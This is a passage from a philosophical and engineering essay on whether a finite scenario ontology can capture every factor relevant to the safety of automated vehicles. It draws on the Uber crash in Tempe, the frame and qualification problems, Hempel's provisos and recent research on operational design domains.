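Koopman describes two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The vehicle should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding a movable pole, and the vehicle should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

An ontology that lists only the three parts gives both scenes the same description, although they call for different behaviour, so it is not relevance complete. But this isn't open texture, because no English speaker would hesitate to say that each scene contains a stop sign and a person. The list lacks a relation that distinguishes "fixed in the ground" from "held in the hand", and the testers can add it. Koopman presents the pair as a new combination of familiar attributes.

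The same goes for another of Koopman's examples, a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. People know that the shirt is not a traffic sign, but the vehicle's detector might classify it as one.

A case of real open texture is harder to construct. Suppose a water main bursts on the campus, and a student borrows a stop sign from nearby roadworks and stands in the road with it to hold back traffic. The sign is genuine and she is using it for its normal purpose, but no authority put it there. A traffic court and a safety engineer could reasonably disagree about whether the shuttle is facing a stop sign, and the testers who put "stop sign" on the list probably never considered the question. The shuttle should obviously stop either way, so the unsettled category makes no difference to safety, unlike the omission in Koopman's pair, which could cause a crash even though the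 categories there are settled.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

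| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the neighbouring lane and static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the test vehicle's way |
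| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The software used an object's classification to predict where it would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an "other" would stay still. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured velocity that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained, and it then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms.

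In ordinary usage, a person walking beside a bicycle is a pedestrian, so the software's changing classifications of the woman pushing a bicycle do not reflect a real gap between "pedestrian" and "bicyclist". The A.U.T.O. ontology gives the same result because it defines a pedestrian as a human who is not driving a vehicle, and the NTSB applied Arizona's rules for pedestrians to her. The software also kept returning to "vehicle", which a borderline between walking and cycling would not explain.

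The situation had also been foreseen. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they had met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained the operators for this, partly with motorised dummies. The NTSB concluded that the company should have anticipated the risk. The collision therefore involved an ordinary omission from the software's predictions and a failure of recognition. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, cite the collision to argue that human categories differ from a machine's, which is a separate problem from open texture.

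The crash also had causes outside the software. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### Replacing categories with measurements

Testers could instead avoid everyday categories and describe objects by position, extent and speed, dividing each numerical scale into intervals that leave no gaps. It may still be unclear what counts as one object, such as whether the bicycle is part of the woman, but their combined outline is enough for braking.

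A rough calculation suggests this could have helped in Tempe. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the vehicle was travelling at 44.8 mph and was about 74 metres from the point of impact. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, and with no delay, the vehicle needed about 42 metres to stop. The lidar had first detected the woman 5.2 seconds before impact. If the software had kept her positions from then on and projected her movement across the road, the vehicle would have had room to stop, however the software classified her.

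Uber made a change of this kind after the crash, so that the software kept an object's previous positions even when its classification changed. The company then reran the sensor data with newer software and reported that the vehicle would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is limited evidence for relying on measurements, because the newer software included other changes and also classified the woman correctly. In Volvo's simulations, its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. But that system also relies on categories, because it is designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists.

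Hart says a general rule against killing works because killing almost always outweighs whatever else is happening, and the exceptions are few. Simple physical rules can be expected to cover many cases for a similar reason. A vehicle should nearly always avoid a large solid object in its path, whether it is a pedestrian, a robot or something nobody has a word for.

The reply is much weaker for the rest of driving. When the worker in Koopman's example turns the sign from "stop" to "slow", its position, extent and speed are the same as before, but the vehicle should now go. The testers would have to add what the sign means. Intention raises the same problem. A child standing at the kerb has a speed of zero whether she is waiting for a friend or about to run after a ball, and a forecast based only on her motion would predict that she stays there. A vehicle that stopped for everything that might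 move would hardly get anywhere, and Uber had added its one-second delay to avoid needless braking.

Right of way also depends on legal categories. Under the Arizona law that the NTSB quotes, a pedestrian must yield to vehicles when crossing anywhere other than in a marked crosswalk or "an unmarked crosswalk at an intersection". An unmarked crosswalk has no paint for a camera to detect. Software can calculate its location from the shape of the intersection, but only after somebody has interpreted the law.

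Drivers in Arizona must also "exercise due care" to avoid hitting any pedestrian, even one who should have yielded. Hart uses due care as an example of a standard that lawmakers deliberately leave open because they cannot foresee which precautions will be needed or how burdensome they will be. Testers can turn the standard into numbers for a particular scenario, such as a minimum gap and a maximum speed. But they have to reconsider those numbers when the circumstances change, and they can do so in advance only for circumstances they have thought of.

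## The frame problem and the qualification problem

In the 1960s, computer scientists who wanted robots to plan by logical deduction had to write down what each action does. The frame problem arose because the list of things an action leaves unchanged seemed endless, and the qualification problem arose because the list of things that could make the action fail seemed endless too. Logicians have largely solved the original frame problem by starting from the assumption that a list is complete, even though either problem can look like proof that a finite list of dimensions must leave something out.

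### What an action leaves unchanged

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in conversation. The proof failed at first because none of their premises stated that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They could add that premise, but other actions would need similar premises for every fact that can change, which they called a fluent. With n actions and m fluents, they might have to write mn such statements, which logicians now call frame axioms.

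Suppose the planning software for the campus shuttle represents 100 actions and 1,000 fluents. With one frame axiom for each pair in which the action leaves the fluent unchanged, it needs almost 100,000 axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number at roughly twice that, because a fluent that stays true and a fluent that stays false need separate axioms. Nearly all of these axioms would state something obvious, such as that opening the doors does not change the colour of the library.

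Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, found a much shorter way to write them. Brachman and Levesque explain his method with the fluent "broken", and the same steps work for a slippery road. Let Slippery(x, s) mean that road x is slippery in situation s, and let do(a, s) be the situation that results when action a happens in s. ("Action" here includes events such as frost.) The engineers know that frost and oil spills make a road slippery and that gritting cures it:

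a = freeze(x) ∨ a = spill(x) → Slippery(x, do(a, s))

a = grit(x) → ¬Slippery(x, do(a, s))

From these two axioms, a reasoner cannot tell whether a road that was not slippery is still not slippery after the shuttle's doors open. The decisive step is to assume that the axioms list every way in which the fluent can change:

¬Slippery(x, s) ∧ Slippery(x, do(a, s)) → a = freeze(x) ∨ a = spill(x)

Slippery(x, s) ∧ ¬Slippery(x, do(a, s)) → a = grit(x)

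Brachman and Levesque openly label this a "completeness assumption". As long as freezing, spilling and gritting are different actions, the four statements together are equivalent to a single one, the successor state axiom:

Slippery(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = freeze(x) ∨ a = spill(x) ∨ (Slippery(x, s) ∧ a ≠ grit(x))

The engineers now need one successor state axiom for each fluent and one axiom for each action stating when that action is possible, for a total of 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. They also need axioms stating that differently named actions are different, but those follow a fixed pattern. The length of each successor state axiom depends on how many actions affect its fluent, which is usually few, so these axioms stay fairly short.

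Suppose wet leaves fall on the road. If the engineers listed leaf fall among the 100 actions but did not connect it with slipperiness, the reasoner will prove that the road is still not slippery. If they did not list it, their notation has no term for the event. The longer version would have been no safer, because engineers who had not thought of leaves as slippery would have written a frame axiom saying that falling leaves do not affect slipperiness. Reiter showed how to derive what stays the same from a list of causes, but his method assumes that the list is complete, which is the point in dispute.

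In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) accepts that Reiter's assumption breaks down in realistically complex domains. A robot that drives up to a table will be next to the table, but depending on its route, it may also end up next to a chair. Nobody can list exactly when that will happen. Schubert would settle for a weaker axiom, that the robot comes to be next to a chair only by driving to the chair or to something near it.

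But he denies that such axioms require omniscience. People in a room usually know whether anyone has painted the walls, and people who make a plan can keep others from interfering, which gives them practical certainty. If the blue paint dries green, they can revise their axioms. This defence is good for events that people can watch, but weaker for the yellow coat, because an observer at the crossing would see the coat without learning that it affects the braking.

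### The potato in the tailpipe

An action can also fail even when its normal effects are on the list. In McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example, the page with the number may be missing, somebody may have inked the number out, or the phone system may be out of order. They give seven such exceptions and remark that they could think of as many more as they wished, so excluding each one separately is impractical.

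McCarthy (1977) named this the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. One of his examples is the rule that people can use a boat to cross a river. A rowboat needs oars and must not leak. For a diesel boat, a critic might add the condition that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack.

In the best-known example, a potato in the tailpipe stops a car from starting, but hardly anyone checks for one. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, credits the example to McCarthy and explains why a robot should not have to check either. If "no potato in the tailpipe" were an ordinary precondition, the robot would have to verify it and countless others before every trip. Even a check would not guarantee a clear tailpipe, since somebody could block it while the robot was walking round to the driver's door.

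McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) develops the point with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When the puzzler rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he is told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Nothing in the puzzle's wording excludes any of this. Most people assume that the puzzle mentions everything that matters, and McCarthy wanted a formal rule for making that assumption.

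### Assuming that nothing else is wrong

His rule is circumscription. To apply it to the shuttle, the engineers would first state that the shuttle stops for a pedestrian in its path unless something prevents it. They would then add what they know about things that prevent it from stopping, such as ice or a brake fault. If the known facts do not imply that any such thing is present, circumscription lets a reasoner conclude that nothing prevents the shuttle from stopping, without having to show that there is no exception.

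In the formal version, A(P) is a statement of the known facts about a property P. The circumscription of P in A(P) is:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ can be any property. If Φ fits all the facts about P and applies only to things that have P, then everything with P must also have Φ. P therefore applies to as few things as the facts allow. If the facts name three blocks, it follows that there are no others.

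Circumscription also handles the either/or statements that produce a contradiction under the closed-world assumption. If we know only that A or B is a block, McCarthy's rule implies that either A is the only block or B is.

Reiter's default logic, also from 1980, reaches similar conclusions in a different way. It adds rules of the form "if α holds, and β is consistent with what is known, conclude β". For the shuttle, α could be "a pedestrian is in the path" and β "the shuttle stops". When a pedestrian is in the path, the reasoner then concludes that the shuttle stops unless this contradicts its other information.

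Both methods are non-monotonic, which means that a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Suppose the engineers discover that the network misses people in yellow. Once they enter this fact and record that a pedestrian is wearing yellow, the reasoner no longer concludes that the shuttle will stop for her.

Such rules needed further work to produce the right conclusions. Thielscher describes a robot that glues a block to a table, after which the block cannot move, which counts as one abnormality. A reasoner that only minimizes abnormalities may instead conclude that the gluing failed for no reason, which is also one abnormality and leaves the block free to move. Thielscher uses default logic to assume that *causes* of abnormality are absent unless the facts support them. The reasoner then concludes that the gluing succeeds and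 the block stays where it is. This method corrects the inference, but it cannot supply a fact that the engineers left out.

The conclusion that the boat is usable is correct, McCarthy writes, only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Someone solving a puzzle can treat circumscription as a valid inference, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". A simulator resembles the puzzle because its programmers put in everything it contains. Testers who find no failure in simulation and conclude that the shuttle is safe on the campus are in effect circumscribing, so their conclusion is a conjecture.

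He also points out that the result depends on which predicates are used to express the facts. This matters for a scenario ontology. If the testers' records have no entry for colour, the conjecture that nothing prevents the shuttle from stopping stands, because nobody can enter the one fact that should cancel it.

### The same assumption in physics

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel found a similar gap in scientific laws. In *Provisoes* (1988), he describes a bar magnet broken in two. If the halves hang from threads, close together and at the same height, the theory of magnetism predicts that they will turn until they form a straight line. A strong magnetic field or a draught could prevent this, and the theory does not rule out either. To derive the prediction, a physicist has to add a proviso that the magnets turn only under the forces they exert on each other.

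Hempel treats a proviso as the assumption that the description of a case is complete, meaning that it includes every factor that affects the outcome, known or unknown. This is close to relevance completeness, but a proviso covers only one application of a theory, whereas a scenario ontology must be complete for every situation the vehicle could meet.

A theory cannot guarantee its own provisos, because it describes certain kinds of influence without settling what other kinds exist. Astronomers who calculate the motion of a double star from gravity alone assume that there are no electric, magnetic or frictional forces and, Hempel adds, no "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". Newton's mechanics can express this assumption as "the total force equals the gravitational force", because the f in f = ma stands for the total force on a body, but the astronomers still have to know that they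 have counted every force.

Replacing "always" with "probably" doesn't remove the difficulty. A physicist cannot get the probability from the theory of magnetism, because the theory contains no law about how often draughts or stray fields interfere. McCarthy objects instead that people adopt the normal reading of the river puzzle before they have thought of sea monsters, and so before they could assign them a probability. Neither objection rules out measuring how often a prediction fails in practice.

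When a prediction fails, scientists usually look for an influence of a familiar kind. The gravity of an undiscovered planet, Neptune, pulled Uranus off its calculated orbit, and astronomers needed no new concept to describe the cause. Hempel's other example is a photographic plate that turned black in a closed drawer, which led physicists to accept a new kind of radiation. An untried combination of listed values is like Neptune, but the yellow coat is more like the blackened plate, because the testers' existing vocabulary cannot describe what went wrong.

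Physicists make excellent predictions even though they rely on provisos, so unstated assumptions do not by themselves discredit a method. But Hempel sets a limit on provisos, because a theory would predict nothing if scientists blamed every failed prediction on some unspecified disturbance. Likewise, a company's safety claim would predict nothing if the company attributed each collision to an unlisted factor and left the claim unchanged.

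### Whether anything could be relevant

In the late 1970s, philosophers began using the name "frame problem" for a broader question about relevance. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards their objections under that name as only superficially related to the original problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates their question with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot must update its record of the cup's location. The room temperature and the teapot have not changed, but if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. It is hard to see how the robot could know it had found every such consequence without checking everything it knows.

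In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett called this a "new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers had missed. Jerry Fodor compared it to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking". In his view, anything could be relevant to an action's consequences, just as evidence from any field could bear on a scientific theory, and nobody can set limits beforehand. Koopman's case of the yellow clothing fits this view, because few people asked to list what affects a car's braking would have mentioned whether its training images included construction zones.

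Telling the robot to consider only relevant facts does not help, because relevance depends on the task. The cup now being within reach of the teapot matters if the robot is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the context would themselves depend on a broader context, which would need further rules, and so on without end.

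Drew McDermott replied that people miss consequences too. Most programs update only what an action directly changes and leave the rest alone, and a robot that does this will occasionally lose an object, such as a spoon. Fodor objected that appeals to human limitations do not explain how to decide what to check and what to ignore. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars (2005) suggested that no central process has to make that decision. On their account, many specialist processes in the brain work in parallel to determine what is relevant, and a shared "global workspace" combines their contributions.

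If they are right, a machine might detect the spoon when it rattles, even though nobody had programmed it to watch for spoons. That could make the shuttle safer on the road. It would help the testers less, because they have to choose their dimensions before they run a simulation, and a simulated cup contains a spoon only if a programmer put one there.

Fodor's claim is also easy to overstate. In one of his own examples, he defines a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when his refrigerator is on, so switching the refrigerator off changes a property of every particle in the universe. Fodor was attacking the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged, which holds only for a suitable choice of predicates. But the example also shows that an ontology can omit a property of everything in the universe without losing anything useful. Even if every property could turn out to matter,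 a property missing from a particular list may not matter.

### From endless exceptions to a missing dimension

These problems suggest the following argument against complete scenario ontologies:

1. However many conditions for safe stopping the engineers list, some further circumstance could make the shuttle fail while all the listed conditions hold.
2. For any finite scenario ontology, at least one such circumstance involves a property that the ontology cannot express.
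3. That circumstance can occur where the shuttle operates.
4. If an ontology cannot express a factor that can change whether the system behaves safely, it is not relevance complete.

It follows that no finite scenario ontology is relevance complete.

The technical frame problem supports none of these premises. It concerns how to infer efficiently what stays the same, given the actions, fluents and effects, so it assumes a fixed vocabulary. The philosophical version is a reason to doubt that testers could tell in advance which properties to include, but they might still include the right ones. The qualification problem does support the argument, because Premise 1 is a statement of it. The telephone, boat and potato examples make that premise hard to deny.

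But premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because a short vocabulary can sometimes express an endless list of exceptions. The shuttle's testers can exclude infinitely many dangerous combinations of speed, distance and friction with the single condition d − vt − v²/(2μg) > 0. Similarly, a potato, a rag and a plug of snow in a tailpipe all keep the exhaust gas in, so a mechanic who measures the pressure there has covered all of them, along with obstacles that nobody has imagined. Newton's total force covers every push and pull on a star in the same way. Premise 2 is false of any system whose failures all depend on a few quantities that engineers can name.

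Engineers have no such shortcut for the shuttle's neural network. Anything that makes the network miss a pedestrian has to reach it through the camera, so the image plays a role similar to that of the total force. But engineers would also need a short list of image properties that determine whether the network detects a person, and the IIHS tests suggest they are far from having one. The institute knew exactly what its dummy was wearing and still could not explain why reflective strips made two of the three cars fail. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for learned perception, but it is supported by unexpected results like these, not by logic.

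Whether premise 3 is true depends on where the shuttle runs. People do wear yellow coats, but no shuttle will ever meet a sea monster or a winged horse, even though both are easy to add to a list of conceivable exceptions. A company might try to make the premise false by restricting where the shuttle runs and stating formal assumptions about that environment. Even if all four premises are true, they don't show how often the missing factor causes harm. For example, drivers do not check their tailpipes for potatoes, and their cars nearly always start.

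## Whether infinitely many dimensions can matter

A more direct argument that every scenario ontology is incomplete is that a finite list cannot cover the world's infinitely many features. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), by Poddey, Brade and colleagues, engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, develops this argument for automated driving. It covers the vehicle and its task as well as the road.

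### Purpose, context and realization

In their account, an open context has "infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects", so nobody can give a formally complete description of it. They place the context C in a "validation triangle" with the purpose P and the realization R, which also resist complete description. The context might be German motorways in daytime. The purpose is what the system is for, such as driving there without a human driver, and the realization is the machine engineers build to do it. A description of any one of the three depends on the other two.

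The shuttle's purpose is hard to write down because nobody can decide in advance how the shuttle should behave in every situation. Hart made much the same point about legal rules. The realization is hard to describe because its behaviour results from many interacting parts, which can produce effects that nobody at the shuttle company designed, such as the network missing yellow coats.

Which features of the context matter depends on the machine, as the IIHS tests showed for clothing. Poddey and colleagues give the example that metal structures can matter to a vehicle that uses radar. Heat radiation is irrelevant unless the vehicle has a sensor for it or the heat disturbs another part of the vehicle. If the shuttle company replaced its camera with radar, it could probably drop coat colour from its list, but it might have to add the metal railings beside the crossing.

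### The deductive gap

Engineers get from an idea to a product by repeatedly replacing one description with another that is simpler or more specific. Poddey and colleagues call every such step a deduction, even when it generalises from observations. The new description can stand in for the old one only under certain assumptions, which engineers often leave unstated. If an assumption is false, there can be a "deductive gap", where the product satisfies the new description but fails the old one.

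The shuttle's testers took such a step when they replaced "stops for pedestrians on the campus" with "stops at every speed, distance and friction in our three ranges". The replacement works only if nothing else affects stopping. Further refinement can't restore a missing factor. The testers could divide the friction range into ice, wet leaves and gravel, but clothing would still be missing from the description. To include it, they would have to go back to the step where they left it out.

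Tests often fail to expose the gap because testers derive them from the same simplified description. A passed test then appears to confirm a false assumption. Poddey and colleagues call this a "misleading argument" and consider it more harmful than missing evidence. They want engineers to state every assumption, find evidence for it, and keep monitoring it after release with methods that don't share the original model's limits.

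Practice seems to fall short of this. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people involved in automated driving, who reported that teams do not always make clear that their assumptions about the context are assumptions. Teams also cannot set up a monitor for an assumption that nobody has noticed. Poddey and colleagues accept that some false assumptions will be discovered only when they cause serious harm.

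They aim for a system without unreasonable risk, and they do not conclude that automated vehicles can never be safe enough. A "perfectly valid" system would carry no risk at all, and they think only an omniscient observer could say exactly which systems qualify.

### Infinitely many features, or new ones

The description of an open context combines two claims, that it has infinitely many characteristics and that new ones appear over time. Neither implies the other. Suppose exactly three factors affect the shuttle's braking in January, and all three are on the list. In March the university gives new students reflective sashes that confuse the network. The list is now incomplete, although there were never more than four relevant factors. Conversely, a robot in a sealed warehouse that nothing new ever enters could still depend on infinitely many features if the brightness of every point on the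 floor mattered separately.

The two claims also call for different responses. If the relevant features were infinite but fixed, the testers would never finish their list, but their old results would remain valid. If the features are few but changing, the testers can finish the list but must keep checking it. The "ongoing validation" that Poddey and colleagues recommend after release mainly helps when the features change.

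Some changes need no new dimension. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe "covariate shift", in which some inputs become more or less frequent while the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, engineers might train a vision model on daytime images and then use it at night. If time of day is already on the list of dimensions, testers need to run more tests at night but don't need to add a dimension. The sashes are different because no existing dimension describes them.

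It is easier to defend the claim that a street's characteristics change than the claim that it has infinitely many of them. Anyone can see electric scooters arrive on a street that had none, but no observation could show that the number of characteristics is infinite.

### The ugly duckling theorem

To use infinity against relevance completeness, a critic would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. An open context has infinitely many characteristics.
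2. A finite ontology has finitely many dimensions.
3. Every finite ontology therefore leaves out some characteristics.
4. At least one of the omitted characteristics can change whether the system behaves safely.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two, because one dimension can cover infinitely many characteristics. The pressure in a tailpipe, for example, covers every possible blockage. Step 3 is true anyway, since the shuttle's list leaves out shoelaces, but step 4 needs its own evidence. Poddey and colleagues are more careful than this critic, writing that the part of the context engineers expect to be relevant might not match the part that is.

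Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" shows that counting characteristics can establish little. If similarity were just a matter of how many properties two things share, the theorem would make an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans. Blumson examines the theorem in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a simple version, in which belonging to any given set of objects counts as a property. With n objects there are 2ⁿ sets. A set that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such sets, whichever two objects we choose.

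A pedestrian in a blue coat (b), a pedestrian in a yellow coat (y), a delivery robot (r) and a van (v) are on the campus. These four objects form 2⁴ = 16 sets, and any two of the objects appear together in 2² = 4 of those sets.

| Pair | Sets that contain both | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The two pedestrians | {b, y}, {b, y, r}, {b, y, v}, {b, y, r, v} | 4 |
| The pedestrian in blue and the van | {b, v}, {b, v, y}, {b, v, r}, {b, y, r, v} | 4 |

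For each pair of objects, another four sets contain only the first, four contain only the second and four contain neither. By this count, the pedestrian in blue has as much in common with the van as with the other pedestrian.

We get a more sensible answer only by choosing some predicates and ignoring the rest. With just "human" and "has wheels", the two pedestrians share one property, while the pedestrian in blue and the van share none. If the robot is yellow and the testers add "yellow" to their vocabulary, the pedestrian in yellow shares one property with the other pedestrian and one with the robot, even though nothing on the campus has changed.

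In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) classed both his theorem and Goodman's puzzle about "grue" as forms of relativity that come from logic and language. "Grue" is an invented word that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue.

The theorem holds for four objects, so the problem does not arise from there being infinitely many properties, although Blumson notes that most discussions of the theorem stress this. His solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are. In a braking test, a property's importance is its effect on braking, which the testers have to find out from the shuttle and its surroundings.

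Blumson also counts the predicates that can apply to a die because of the number it lands on. Six outcomes give 2⁶ = 64 predicates, including "lands on an even number" and "lands on three or five", but one dimension with six values determines which of them are true. So the number of possible descriptions grows much faster than the number of factors behind them, and infinitely many descriptions do not entail infinitely many relevant factors. The same goes for situations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that it is impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation, but that would be true even if only speed, distance and friction mattered.

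The theorem also does not show that the relevant factors are few. The frame problem still raises the worry that anything might turn out to be relevant, but supposing that there are infinitely many dimensions does not strengthen that worry.

### A complete list of pixels

A defender of finite lists can go further and list every possible frame from the shuttle's camera, which seems to leave nothing out. If each frame has two million pixels and each pixel takes 24 bits, a frame consists of 48 million bits. There are therefore 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible frames, a number that has more than 14 million digits but is finite.

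However many characteristics the campus has, they can affect the network's response to a frame only by changing at least one pixel. The two million pixel values are therefore a complete, finite list of that camera's single-frame inputs. They can represent how a yellow coat changes the image, and how any coat not yet designed would change it. Scenario catalogues derived from physical principles are based on a similar assumption, that everything that matters acts through a few known channels.

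The argument also holds if the network uses past frames or other sensors. If it uses the last minute of video at 30 frames per second, its input is 1,800 frames, or 86.4 billion bits, which is still finite. Adding digital readings from radar or lidar also keeps the input finite. A hardware fault might change the response without changing any pixel, but the testers are not looking for malfunctions.

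So a neural network still depends on only finitely many inputs in an infinite world, but its list of pixels is not enough to determine whether the shuttle is safe.

The camera could record the same frame on two afternoons, showing an empty road with a van parked at the kerb, when on one of them a child is behind the van, about to run out. The network responds identically to both frames, so the shuttle keeps going at 20 km/h. It passes the van on one afternoon and hits the child on the other. The two situations have the same description, O(s) = O(s′), but different outcomes, so the pixel list is not relevance complete. It contains everything that can affect the network's response to the frame, but not everything that determines whether the response is safe.

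The defender might answer that a careful driver slows down beside any parked van. On this view, a response to an image is safe only if it would turn out well in every situation that could have produced that image. This standard is too strict, because almost any image is compatible with some disaster. Intact asphalt could hide a cavity, for example, and a shuttle that had to allow for every such danger could never drive. The testers have to decide which hidden dangers are likely enough to count, and to do that they need to talk about vans and children and estimate how often a child is behind a van.

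The list also gives no information about which images occur. Most possible frames look like random noise, and no camera on the campus will ever record them. The testers couldn't try every frame either. Even if they recorded each pixel only as light or dark, they would have 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells to cover, a number with more than 600,000 digits. They need to concentrate on images the campus is likely to produce, so they must know something about the probability distribution of those images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out that characterising this distribution requires, among other things, a "well-defined and validated ODD" from which to sample the data. Testers who begin with pixels therefore still need a description of the campus in ordinary terms.

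Finally, pixel values don't specify what the shuttle ought to do. Somebody has to look at a frame and decide that the shuttle should brake. In the terms of the validation triangle, the list covers the input to the realization but leaves out the purpose and most of the context.

### The domain a network has learned

The pixel list is therefore complete for the network's input, but the testers can't use it to plan tests. They can plan from the short list in human terms, though it may omit things that affect the network's output. Ryan and McDermid argue that the conditions under which a learned component works differ from the human description of them, because the component processes arrays of numbers. In their example, the object detector YOLO v5 labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus. People who write an ODD tend to include fog and rain because these make driving hard for people,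 but other conditions may be harder for a network.

Ryan and McDermid think a tighter human description and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence. They propose that engineers use the human description to design the network, then examine the trained network to find out where it works. The engineers would analyse the gaps and look for ways to manage them elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the network only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy, because retraining could again move the boundary between where the network works and where it doesn't. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Somebody would have to translate the network's internal numbers into terms that a safety engineer can use.

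More recent work supports their diagnosis. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the boundaries of an ODD do not always match the boundaries in the data that matter to a learned component, and that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, but the detector may also fail to learn a European sign inside the ODD. This can happen because the sign is rare and appears in few training images, or because the training settings that gave the best overall score worked poorly for that sign.

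Methods for recovering a domain from data already exist. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded operating condition as a point in a space of parameters. Around point i they place a function αᵢ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions into a single score for any condition x:

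α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a set threshold. This can reveal a boundary that no expert would have drawn by hand, but only within the parameters already chosen. If the shuttle's engineers used speed, distance and friction, the encounters with the blue coat and the yellow coat would map to the same point. If they marked the first as inside the domain and the second as outside, that point would have both labels, which the method does not allow. Christensen and colleagues leave such conflicts to whoever manages the data. An engineer who deleted one of the two records as an error would lose the best evidence that a dimension was missing.

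Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, come closer to probing a network. They start with a set of images, the network's errors on them and a list of dimensions from an ODD. A second model, CLIP, labels each image on every dimension, and a search algorithm looks for combinations of labels with unusually many errors. In one experiment, they tested whether an image classifier recognised a person in each of 202,599 photographs of faces. It was right 94.4% of the time, but the seven worst groups the method found all involved hats. According to the labels supplied with the photographs, the error rate for women in hats was 69%. The classifier often labelled such pictures "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object.

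The method could find the yellow coat in the same way, provided clothing colour was on the list. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that it can find weaknesses only along dimensions that somebody has supplied. They compared it with three methods that need no such list because they group images by their similarity in a neural network's internal representation. One of these, Spotlight, found a group of 4,050 photographs with an error rate of 92%. This group overlapped little with the known weak groups, so Spotlight may have picked up a factor that was not on the list. But when the researchers looked through the leading group from each of the three methods, they found it hard to tell what made its photographs distinctive. A team with such a group knows that something is wrong, but not what to add to its ontology or which new images to collect.

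Researchers have also mapped the effective domain of cars already on sale. *OpenLKA* (2025) uses road data to study lane keeping assistance, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The systems had trouble with faint markings, merges, intersections, and sharp turns, where they could not apply enough steering force. Faint markings limit what the camera can make out, but the lack of steering force has nothing to do with perception, so even a complete account of what a network can recognise would not give the domain of the whole vehicle.

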